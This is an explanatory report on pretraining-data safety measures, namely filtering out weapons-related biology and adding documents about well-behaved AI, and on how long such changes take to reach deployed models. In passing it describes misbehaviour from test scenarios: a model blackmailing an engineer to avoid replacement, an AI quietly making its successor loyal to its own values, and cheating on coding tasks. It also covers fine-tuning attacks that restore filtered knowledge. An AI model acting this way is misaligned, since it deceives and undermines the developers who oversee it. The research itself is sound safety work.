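# How long safety changes to AI pretraining data take to reach deployed models, and how many chances remain before 2030

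## What is a data-level safety intervention, and why does it have to wait for a new training run?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a very large collection of text called the corpus. A data-level safety intervention changes the corpus before a model learns from it. The developer might remove documents on how to make a virus more dangerous, or add documents about AI systems that behave well. Most other safety measures act on a model that already exists, either by training it further so that it refuses certain requests or by placing a filter between it and its users. Developers can adjust such a filter while people are using the product. A change to the corpus takes full effect only in models whose training starts afterwards, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is slow and expensive.

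### How developers build a frontier model

A developer first assembles a corpus, the set of files a model will be trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), as well as images, audio and video. The text includes web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, source code, material from partners, and synthetic text generated by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI removes duplicates and filters for quality and safety before training, so filtering itself is routine. The company says it screens for illegal content and personal information, among other things, but does not specify which dangerous subjects, if any, its safety filters cover. Until training begins, a developer can add or delete files at will.

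In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure then shifts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the model receives the first three words, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the fourth. Over a text of N tokens the average error is

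$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and this quantity is the log-perplexity. Lower is better. Developers measure it on held-out text, meaning text they kept out of training.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, gives a deliberately simplified account in which a developer first trains a model to predict a large dataset, then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out its latent capabilities. He concedes that log-perplexity misses some of what happens later, above all the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Still, on this account, much of the model's capability is in place by the time pretraining ends. After that, the developer can train the weights further but cannot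 change the text that produced them.

Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality data such as mathematics, code, long documents and worked instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the task is still next-token prediction and that developers use the word "midtraining" for rather different things. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it broadly as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

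The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the model to long documents. It counts all three stages as base model training. A developer who has kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the end of pretraining can redo midtraining with different data. For Olmo 3, that would take less than a fiftieth of the tokens used in pretraining.

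Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to the good ones. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model that connects it to tools) lets it apply the knowledge. Developers can revise post-training by continuing it on the model already in use, or by repeating the whole stage from the base model with different examples and releasing the result as an update.

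Runtime safeguards include classifiers that check inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. They sit outside the weights, so a developer can change them without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that have the same underlying weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

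The Fable and Mythos release is also a small example of how developers split a repair between a quick fix and a slower one. Anthropic found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation in the Claude app, and is working on correcting it in training for future releases.

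### Filtering and alignment pretraining

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the corpus before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for areas of biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from some 24,000 documents on the subject, then searched their corpus for those terms. They kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms. They sent the rest to a classifier, a small model they had trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and removed those that scored above a threshold. The keyword search would flag a hospital manual that mentions pathogens on every page, but the manual might pass the classifier and stay in the corpus.

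Developers can also run the keyword search alone, which removes more documents. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the pretraining data of their main models because they preferred to lose some harmless biology rather than let hazardous text through. They then trained models from scratch on what remained. Even the full pipeline with the classifier needed less than one percent of the computation used for training.

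A frontier developer would have to filter synthetic text as well as web pages. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. If older models learned about a subject from an unfiltered corpus, the text they generate could pass that knowledge to the new model.

Alignment pretraining works by addition: the developer adds text about AI systems, or gives more weight to text that the corpus already contains, so that the model starts out with better behavioural tendencies. The reasoning is that a model picks up expectations about how AI systems behave from what people have written about them, and people have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive their makers or seize power. (Some of it is science fiction. Some of it is AI safety research.)

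In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) started from 2,671 questions, each of which puts an AI system in a situation with a tempting bad option. In one, the system is designing its successor and could make the successor loyal to the system's own values while appearing to follow the developer's specification. For each question, the team had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation acts properly, with an explanation of why it avoided the bad option. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and film plots, and made up about one percent of the training text.

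Both teams report that their changes made a difference to the finished models, which were small by frontier standards, at 6.9 billion weights.

### Why deleting a document afterwards changes nothing

A language model does not look things up in its corpus. Each batch of text shifts the weights a little during training, and after that the text has done its work. In the simplest version of the procedure, with $\theta_k$ for the weights before step k and $d_k$ for the batch of documents at that step, the rule is

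$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L(d_k; \theta_k)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the prediction error on that batch rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the error fall.

If the developer later deletes batch $d_k$ from the disk, the weights do not change. Subtracting the update made at step $k$ from the final weights would not remove the batch's influence either, because every later update was computed from weights that $d_k$ had already shifted. The exact remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before step $k$ and train again without the batch. That might be acceptable for a single document near the end of the run. But documents on a dangerous subject are scattered through the corpus, and the earliest is probably near the beginning, so removing the influence of all of them would probably mean restarting the run.

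Developers can hide a model's knowledge of a subject in post-training by teaching it to refuse questions, and for many purposes that is enough. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without removing them, so a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. Behaviour may also be hard to change. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) on models that resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. None of this proves that later training can't remove knowledge or tendencies, and researchers have developed methods that try, but it explains why developers would want to change the pretraining data.

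The need to wait for a new training run is a bigger obstacle for filtering than for alignment pretraining. A filter has to remove a document before the model trains on it, but good examples can still be added late in training. Tice and colleagues also tried adding theirs only in midtraining.

Even before training starts, it may in practice be too late to change the corpus. Developers choose the mix of sources beforehand. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used small trial models to decide what the large one would learn from, and a late change puts the results of such trials in doubt. After training starts, a developer could still remove documents that the model has not reached, but the model would keep whatever it had learned from earlier ones. The data freeze is the point after which the corpus for a training run no longer changes in practice.

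Outsiders can rarely tell when a model's pretraining data was frozen. According to OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, the web crawl ended some time before the model's most recent training data. That would fit a pretraining corpus that closed early while later training stages kept adding new material, though the disclosure does not separate the stages. The date of a model's newest training data is therefore a poor guide to when its pretraining data was frozen.

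### Product versions and pretraining generations

A pretraining generation is a base model that a developer trains from scratch at or near its frontier. A product version is anything the developer releases under a name. One generation can include many versions, because the developer can repeat all the later stages on the same base model.

Olmo 3 is a public example of this. The Allen Institute used its base models to make Think models, which reason at length before they answer, Instruct models, which answer directly, and an RL-Zero series for research, which skips fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It later released Olmo 3.1 Think, which has a new version number but came from a longer run of reinforcement learning on the same base model. If the institute had left a dangerous subject in the pretraining data and decided to remove it the day after pretraining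 ended, all of these models, including Olmo 3.1 Think, would still have been built on a base model trained on that subject.

The public often gets only a version number for a closed model, though European law helps a little. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run and includes later development by the same company, including fine-tuning. OpenAI declares that GPT-6 Astra is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and applies its disclosure to all subsequent releases in the lifecycle. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) contain the same declaration.

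Read alongside the guidelines, these declarations would be consistent with a separate pretraining run for each of the three models, but they don't prove it. The line is a response to a question about "model dependencies" on a regulatory form, and a company could give that response without meaning that it trained every weight from scratch. The number of forms may also differ from the number of base models, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows one summary to cover several models or versions in some cases.

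### What a corpus change competes with

If a developer discovers that its current model knows too much about a dangerous technique, it can put a classifier in front of the product, train the model to refuse, or filter the subject out of the pretraining data. Filtering, if it works, keeps a new model from learning the technique in the first place, but it doesn't change the model in use or any later version built on the same base.

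The lead time for the third option, from the decision to adopt a measure to the release of a model that carries it, depends partly on when the decision falls in the training cycle. Suppose the developer trains a new base model every T months and releases it R months after freezing its data. A measure adopted just before a freeze reaches users after R months, while one adopted just after must wait for the next freeze and takes T + R months. If the decision is equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, the average lead time is R + T/2 months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the filter is ready to run on the day of the decision.

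These options can be combined, and a careful developer would probably want several. But safety staff have limited time, and a change to the pretraining data has to wait for a new base model. The value of working on the data, instead of or alongside measures that developers can change on a model already in use, depends on how soon the change can arrive and how many future base models it can still reach.

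Judging whether a safety change will reach deployed models soon enough requires a date. This report uses 2030 because many AI forecasts plan around it and the pretraining generations left before then are few enough to count. It is not a known deadline. If the most dangerous systems arrive in 2028, some of those generations will come too late to matter, and if they arrive in 2035, slow measures will have considerably more time than a count to 2030 suggests.

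## What is gained by changing the pretraining data?

Waiting for a new base model makes sense only if changing the pretraining data does something that quicker measures can't. The best way to test this is to train two models from scratch that differ only in their pretraining data, and compare them. Few teams have done this, because every comparison requires at least one extra training run. Tice and colleagues estimate that training each of their models took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s (high-end AI chips), and frontier models are far larger.

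So far the case for filtering is much stronger than the case for alignment pretraining.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus. For the filtered models, the keyword search alone removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, and the team repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. In midtraining, a strict filter removed 9.36 percent of the documents, and a weaker one, which kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless, removed 4.96 percent.

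The classifier's estimated 0.83 percent share of the computation understates how much machine time filtering takes. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is roughly a seventh of what Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size. But a team has to filter a corpus only once and can train many models on the result.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so the score is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, and the team had trained its unfiltered model only until it reached 50 percent, so the raw score would have been a poor measure of its knowledge. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer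 from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the team checks which answer it gives the highest probability.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

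But post-training achieved much the same. The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which trains small add-ons to scramble the model's internal processing of hazardous text while leaving other processing alone. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version, and it affected general ability about as little. If nobody could tamper with a model, these results would give a developer little reason to wait for a new training run.

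Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, where they tried to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six ways to detect it. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless ones written by language models. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules, had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed documents and no false alarms. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, scored 0.94.

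Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The obvious compromise was to combine the two classifiers, with the small model scanning everything and Sonnet as a further step. The team tried this, and the model they trained on the resulting corpus did slightly *better* on the harmful questions than the model trained without a filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had looked so good. In the end they used the small classifier alone. (A developer who picks a filter by its classification score, without training a model on the filtered data, could easily make the wrong choice.)

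Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The study found no significant loss from filtering on harmless chemistry and biology, code, prose or general knowledge. The results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. The paper gives the model's size only as "medium". The one-third figure is hard to interpret because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Still, the study suggests that a developer can remove some weapons knowledge without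 noticeably damaging the model's knowledge of related science.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked at what happens as models grow. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which is too small for real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They also tested a finer filter. Instead of deleting a whole document, they marked the medical tokens inside it and left those out of the training error. With $m_i = 0$ for a medical token and $m_i = 1$ for any other, the error becomes

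$$L_{\text{filtered}} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

and the model gets no credit for predicting medical text. In a stricter variant, which they call removal, they also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder so that the model couldn't read them as context. An article on hydroponic farming can then stay in the corpus even if one sentence mentions *E. coli*.

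Rathi and Radford measured the damage as a slowdown, $C/C'$, where $C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model and $C'$ is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, the slowdown was around 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Outside medicine, the only loss Rathi and Radford saw was a slight one in biology under token filtering.

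### How much training brings the knowledge back

Filtering pretraining data outperforms post-training safeguards once an attacker can change the model's weights. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as existing post-training safeguards did.

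An attacker may not need hazardous text to defeat a post-training safeguard. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more, but they argue that good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are deliberately harmless. The argument seems plausible for an amateur, but less so for a state or a well-funded group with its own biologists.

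Rathi and Radford found a much smaller advantage for document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. They fine-tuned each of their models on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU, but a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but a tenfold advantage now seems less likely to be a general property of filtering. With every safeguard, larger models also needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to recover, although this amount fell more slowly with size for filtered models.

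Developers may be able to do more than leave text out. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with false biology to midtraining, without success; further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step so that the model gets worse at the chosen text. They alternated gradient ascent on medical text with normal training on a filtered corpus. To bring a model with one billion weights up to the unfiltered level, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. This method would also have to wait for a new training run.

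Resistance to fine-tuning is less valuable for a closed model because the developer keeps the weights, but it would still matter if someone stole them. O'Brien and colleagues add that input classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack, and an attacker who gets past them can extract less from a model that never learned the technique they want.

Filtering the pretraining data does not help if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking did badly. Because the two methods protect against different attacks, they recommend using both. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

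A model that can search the web may find information that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the model can find the information, so can the person using it, and the model adds little. On this view, filtering protects the knowledge that is hard to look up. Their reply holds for a single fact, but it is weaker for a capable agent that can read fifty papers and work out how they fit together, which their 6.9-billion-weight models could not do.

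The same weakness could be useful to a developer of closed models, who could give vetted biologists a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another way to give only some users access, which is to keep dual-use knowledge in separate modules of the model that the developer can switch on or off.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

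Tice and colleagues trained four base models on the same 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, except for changes to the text about AI. The first model was an unfiltered baseline. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, which meant deleting about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they kept the natural discussion of AI and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to one and a similar amount about AI systems misbehaving to the other.

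The test had 4,174 questions. The team had based its synthetic documents on 2,671 of them. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that the team had kept out of those documents, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues reported for the base models, before any post-training.

| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
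|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions for which the model had seen no matching documents. The bad examples had little effect, and none on those questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. Tice and colleagues report that the tendencies from pretraining persisted through further fine-tuning with no harmful purpose. Their changes to the pretraining data did not prevent emergent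 misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave more generally.

The paper describes the loss of capability as minimal. The model with good examples throughout training averaged 45 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 49 percent for the unfiltered model. But it lost 11 points on two of the benchmarks, one of easy science questions and one of everyday physics. With only one training run per variant, some of this difference may be chance, and a frontier developer would want to know how much before adopting the method.

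After post-training, the model trained on text about *misbehaving* AI systems behaved better than the one trained on unfiltered data. If models simply imitated the AI systems described in their training data, it should have behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train out of it.

### Larger tests in 2026

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The team started from a model that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad ones, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without safety training.

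On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the untouched one. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as an impossible coding task on which it could cheat, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents about alignment of either kind make the subject more salient to the model, which would also fit the odd result above. The documents were added after pretraining, so this did not replicate the full method, and OpenAI itself says that earlier exposure might last better. It is still the closest thing to a test at production scale, and the results are discouraging.

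Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models of up to 110 billion weights and up to a billion tokens of documents. In their main experiment, a model that assigns trading crews to voyages was first trained on documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned on examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When later tested on cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones in which the dispatcher ignores the charter and saves money, that rate fell to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation as before.

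The setting was invented, most conditions had only one run, and the model was again trained on the documents after pretraining. But surely more than two percent of the examples in a commercial model's post-training conflict with some principle. If tendencies learned in pretraining are as fragile as these, a developer who waits for a new base model could lose the benefit during the weeks of post-training that follow.

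Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and they report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But they also found that a small set of ordinary chat transcripts, in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma, could reduce such misbehaviour to about zero. A developer can add chat transcripts to post-training without waiting for a new pretraining run.

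Kutasov and colleagues think the two work best together. In a related experiment, Anthropic found that models trained first on documents and then on aligned examples beat models trained on the examples alone, at every amount from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. So documents probably add something. But nobody has shown for a large model that documents add more when they are in the corpus from the beginning, and only that would justify the full wait.

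### Does a model need to know about harm to avoid it?

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to have seen harmful text to recognise it. Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to address this by combining filtering with three other methods. They filtered unsafe web pages with a classifier, rewrote unsafe material in a safer context, added examples of refusals with the moral reasoning behind them, and tagged the remaining unsafe text so that the model could be steered away from producing it. With all four components, attacks on their models succeeded about 8 percent of the time, down from about 39 percent.

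Filtering alone worked less well. Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues (2025), found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on variants of a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining*. The variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and a prompt full of bad examples could still mislead them.

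O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering pretraining data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge, but not propensities. A model can't recite the steps of a laboratory protocol unless it learned them somewhere, and only a small part of the corpus contains them. But it could become rude, or willing to go along with a bad request, without seeing any particular document, so deleting documents wouldn't prevent this. The idea fits the results fairly well. Filtering works best on virology and medicine, and Tice and colleagues got much less from removing discussion of AI than from adding good examples.

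A developer who removes dangerous biology from the pretraining data still wants the model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested whether this works by training filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Their explanation is that a model can easily distinguish text it has trained on from text it hasn't, and refusal requires only that distinction. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make a model refuse one part of a filtered subject and discuss another.

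A related objection is that removing text about AI also removes research on how AI systems deceive people. A model that has never read this research may not understand what it is supposed to avoid, or be much use to safety researchers. Tice and colleagues largely agree. They point out that their filtered model had probably never encountered the considerations involved, whereas the good examples often show an AI system weighing the bad option and rejecting it. Combining filtering with good examples gave about the same result as good examples alone. They see a case for removing a few specific kinds of text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

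### From small models to frontier models

In these from-scratch comparisons, the largest models of publicly known size have 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering grew with model size over a thirtyfold range, which is reassuring, but the trend may not continue. They note that models which learn efficiently might pick up a subject from the few documents that a classifier misses, and frontier models are presumably the most efficient learners. Their experiments suggest that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting a stricter threshold, though this removes more harmless text.

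There is less reason for confidence about alignment pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that pretraining has a stronger influence on larger models, and they acknowledge that their post-training was simpler than that of frontier developers. OpenAI's heavier post-training erased most of the difference.

A direct test would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the change. No outside group could afford that, and a developer would have to pay for a second full training run for a model it did not plan to sell.

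## How long do developers take to adopt such a change?

With no full-scale test to go on, a developer has to decide on evidence from smaller models, prepare the filter or the new documents, and get them into the corpus before the data freeze. Let A be the number of months from a published result to a corpus that is ready to train on. If the result is equally likely to appear at any point in a training cycle of T months, and A is shorter than T, then the chance that a freeze passes while the developer is still preparing is

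$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{A}{T}$$

If a developer trains a new base model every year, a change that takes three months to prepare would miss the next data freeze one time in four and have to wait a year for the next model. Otherwise the preparation would add no delay, so the average added delay would be three months, the same as the preparation time.

Developers don't publish A, but the safety documents they release with their models, called system cards or model cards, give a few rough bounds on it.

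### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

A developer that mentions "safety filtering" could mean routine filtering, which removes illegal, private or poor-quality material that hardly anyone wants back, or filtering for dangerous knowledge, which removes science that many people use for good purposes. The table therefore shows how specific each statement is. It covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't support conclusions about Google DeepMind, Meta or other developers.

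| Model | Date of statement | Stated treatment of pretraining data | Interval from research to stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Unknown |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Filtered again with GPT-4o's filters | 12 months after the GPT-4o statement |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | General description only | No stated use of Anthropic's August 2025 experiment |
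| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Composition changed to improve alignment | 8 months after Tice and colleagues, if related |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI adopted this filter before the main public evidence, which O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues published a year later, so it must have relied on internal evidence or general caution. The card doesn't include the date of the decision, but the pretraining data ran to October 2023, and outside testers were already testing early checkpoints in March 2024. The filter was therefore probably in place by the winter of 2023–24, about five months before the card appeared.

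OpenAI lists weapons material, child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence as targets of the same moderation tools and classifiers. Adding a subject to a filter that already runs on every corpus is presumably much easier than introducing a filter where there was none. OpenAI also wrote that most effective testing and mitigation comes after pretraining, because filtering alone can't address harms that depend on context.

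A year later OpenAI used the filters again for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) singles out hazardous biosecurity knowledge as the main target. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, adds that the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight in the corpus. The twelve months between the two cards is not a measure of adoption time. If anything, the reuse suggests that A can be close to zero once a filter exists. (It could also mean that nobody had improved the filter in a year.)

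OpenAI had an unusually strong motive in this case because, as it explains in the gpt-oss card, it can't add safeguards or revoke access after releasing the weights. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on training data that mentions the company's processing pipeline and the removal of personal information, but not weapons knowledge. The old filters may well be part of that pipeline. Even where OpenAI confirms filtering, an outsider can't tell whether it made much difference, because neither the GPT-4o card nor the gpt-oss card reports how much text the filters removed or how an unfiltered version of the same model would have scored.

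Whether Anthropic has trained its released models on filtered data is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic connected their experiment to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, but they did not say that any released Claude model was trained on the filtered data. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says only that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on "large, diverse datasets". In an unofficial copy of the hub, Anthropic says the filtering for Claude Opus 4.7 included "deduplication and classification", which could mean using a classifier to detect weapons knowledge or badly written web pages.

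Chen and colleagues also cite an older example. Google trained its PaLM 2 language model using conditional training, which puts a special token in front of a document to mark its quality and later uses such tokens to steer the model's output. This changes the pretraining data, but Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns the harmful material and that a user may be able to extract it.

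### Has anyone pretrained a production model for alignment?

In the Astra card, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. This is the closest thing to public confirmation that a developer has adopted such a change, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it added documents, removed them or weighted them differently.

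Tice and colleagues published in January 2026, OpenAI reported its own trial with their documents in March, and Astra came out in September. OpenAI therefore took about two months to test a published dataset on a production-like model and write up the results. The gap between that trial and Astra's release is much less informative. The trial was discouraging, so if OpenAI then put similar documents into Astra's corpus, it did so despite its own results. It seems more likely that the sentence refers to some other change. Even if the paper and Astra's change are connected, the eight months between them include training and release, so adopting the measure would have taken less time.

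Astra's results don't settle the question either. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI changed several parts of training at once, and the card doesn't separate their effects.

The idea is much older than the experiments. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces it through a series of essays. In May 2023 Beren Millidge argued for removing research on alignment and machine learning from training data. In early 2024 the post's author proposed training on fiction about well-behaved AI systems, and in May 2024 Millidge wrote about using synthetic data at pretraining scale. Meanwhile, academic papers on the subject stopped for about two years.

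Tice and colleagues published their comparison 32 months after Millidge's first essay, and OpenAI's sentence about Astra followed eight months later. Most of the delay therefore came before developers had a result to adopt. Chen and colleagues still listed removing papers on AI deception and sabotage as future work in August 2025, 27 months after Millidge had proposed something similar. Someone could have run such a small experiment much earlier, and that might have saved more time than any speed-up after the result was published.

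All of this depends on what companies choose to publish. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, said that the large developers could certainly filter their data "and who knows if they do it". She thinks they keep quiet about pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. A developer that filters for weapons knowledge has some reason to advertise it, so a developer's silence is perhaps weak evidence that it doesn't filter.

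### Where the time goes

Very little of it goes on computation. O'Brien and colleagues needed 2,880 chip-hours to filter a corpus of about 550 billion tokens. At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would take

$$2{,}880 \times \frac{10{,}000}{550} \approx 52{,}000 \text{ chip-hours}$$

or a little over two days on a thousand chips. That is about a fortieth of the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reports for training the larger gpt-oss model. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, and a developer can split it across as many machines as it likes.

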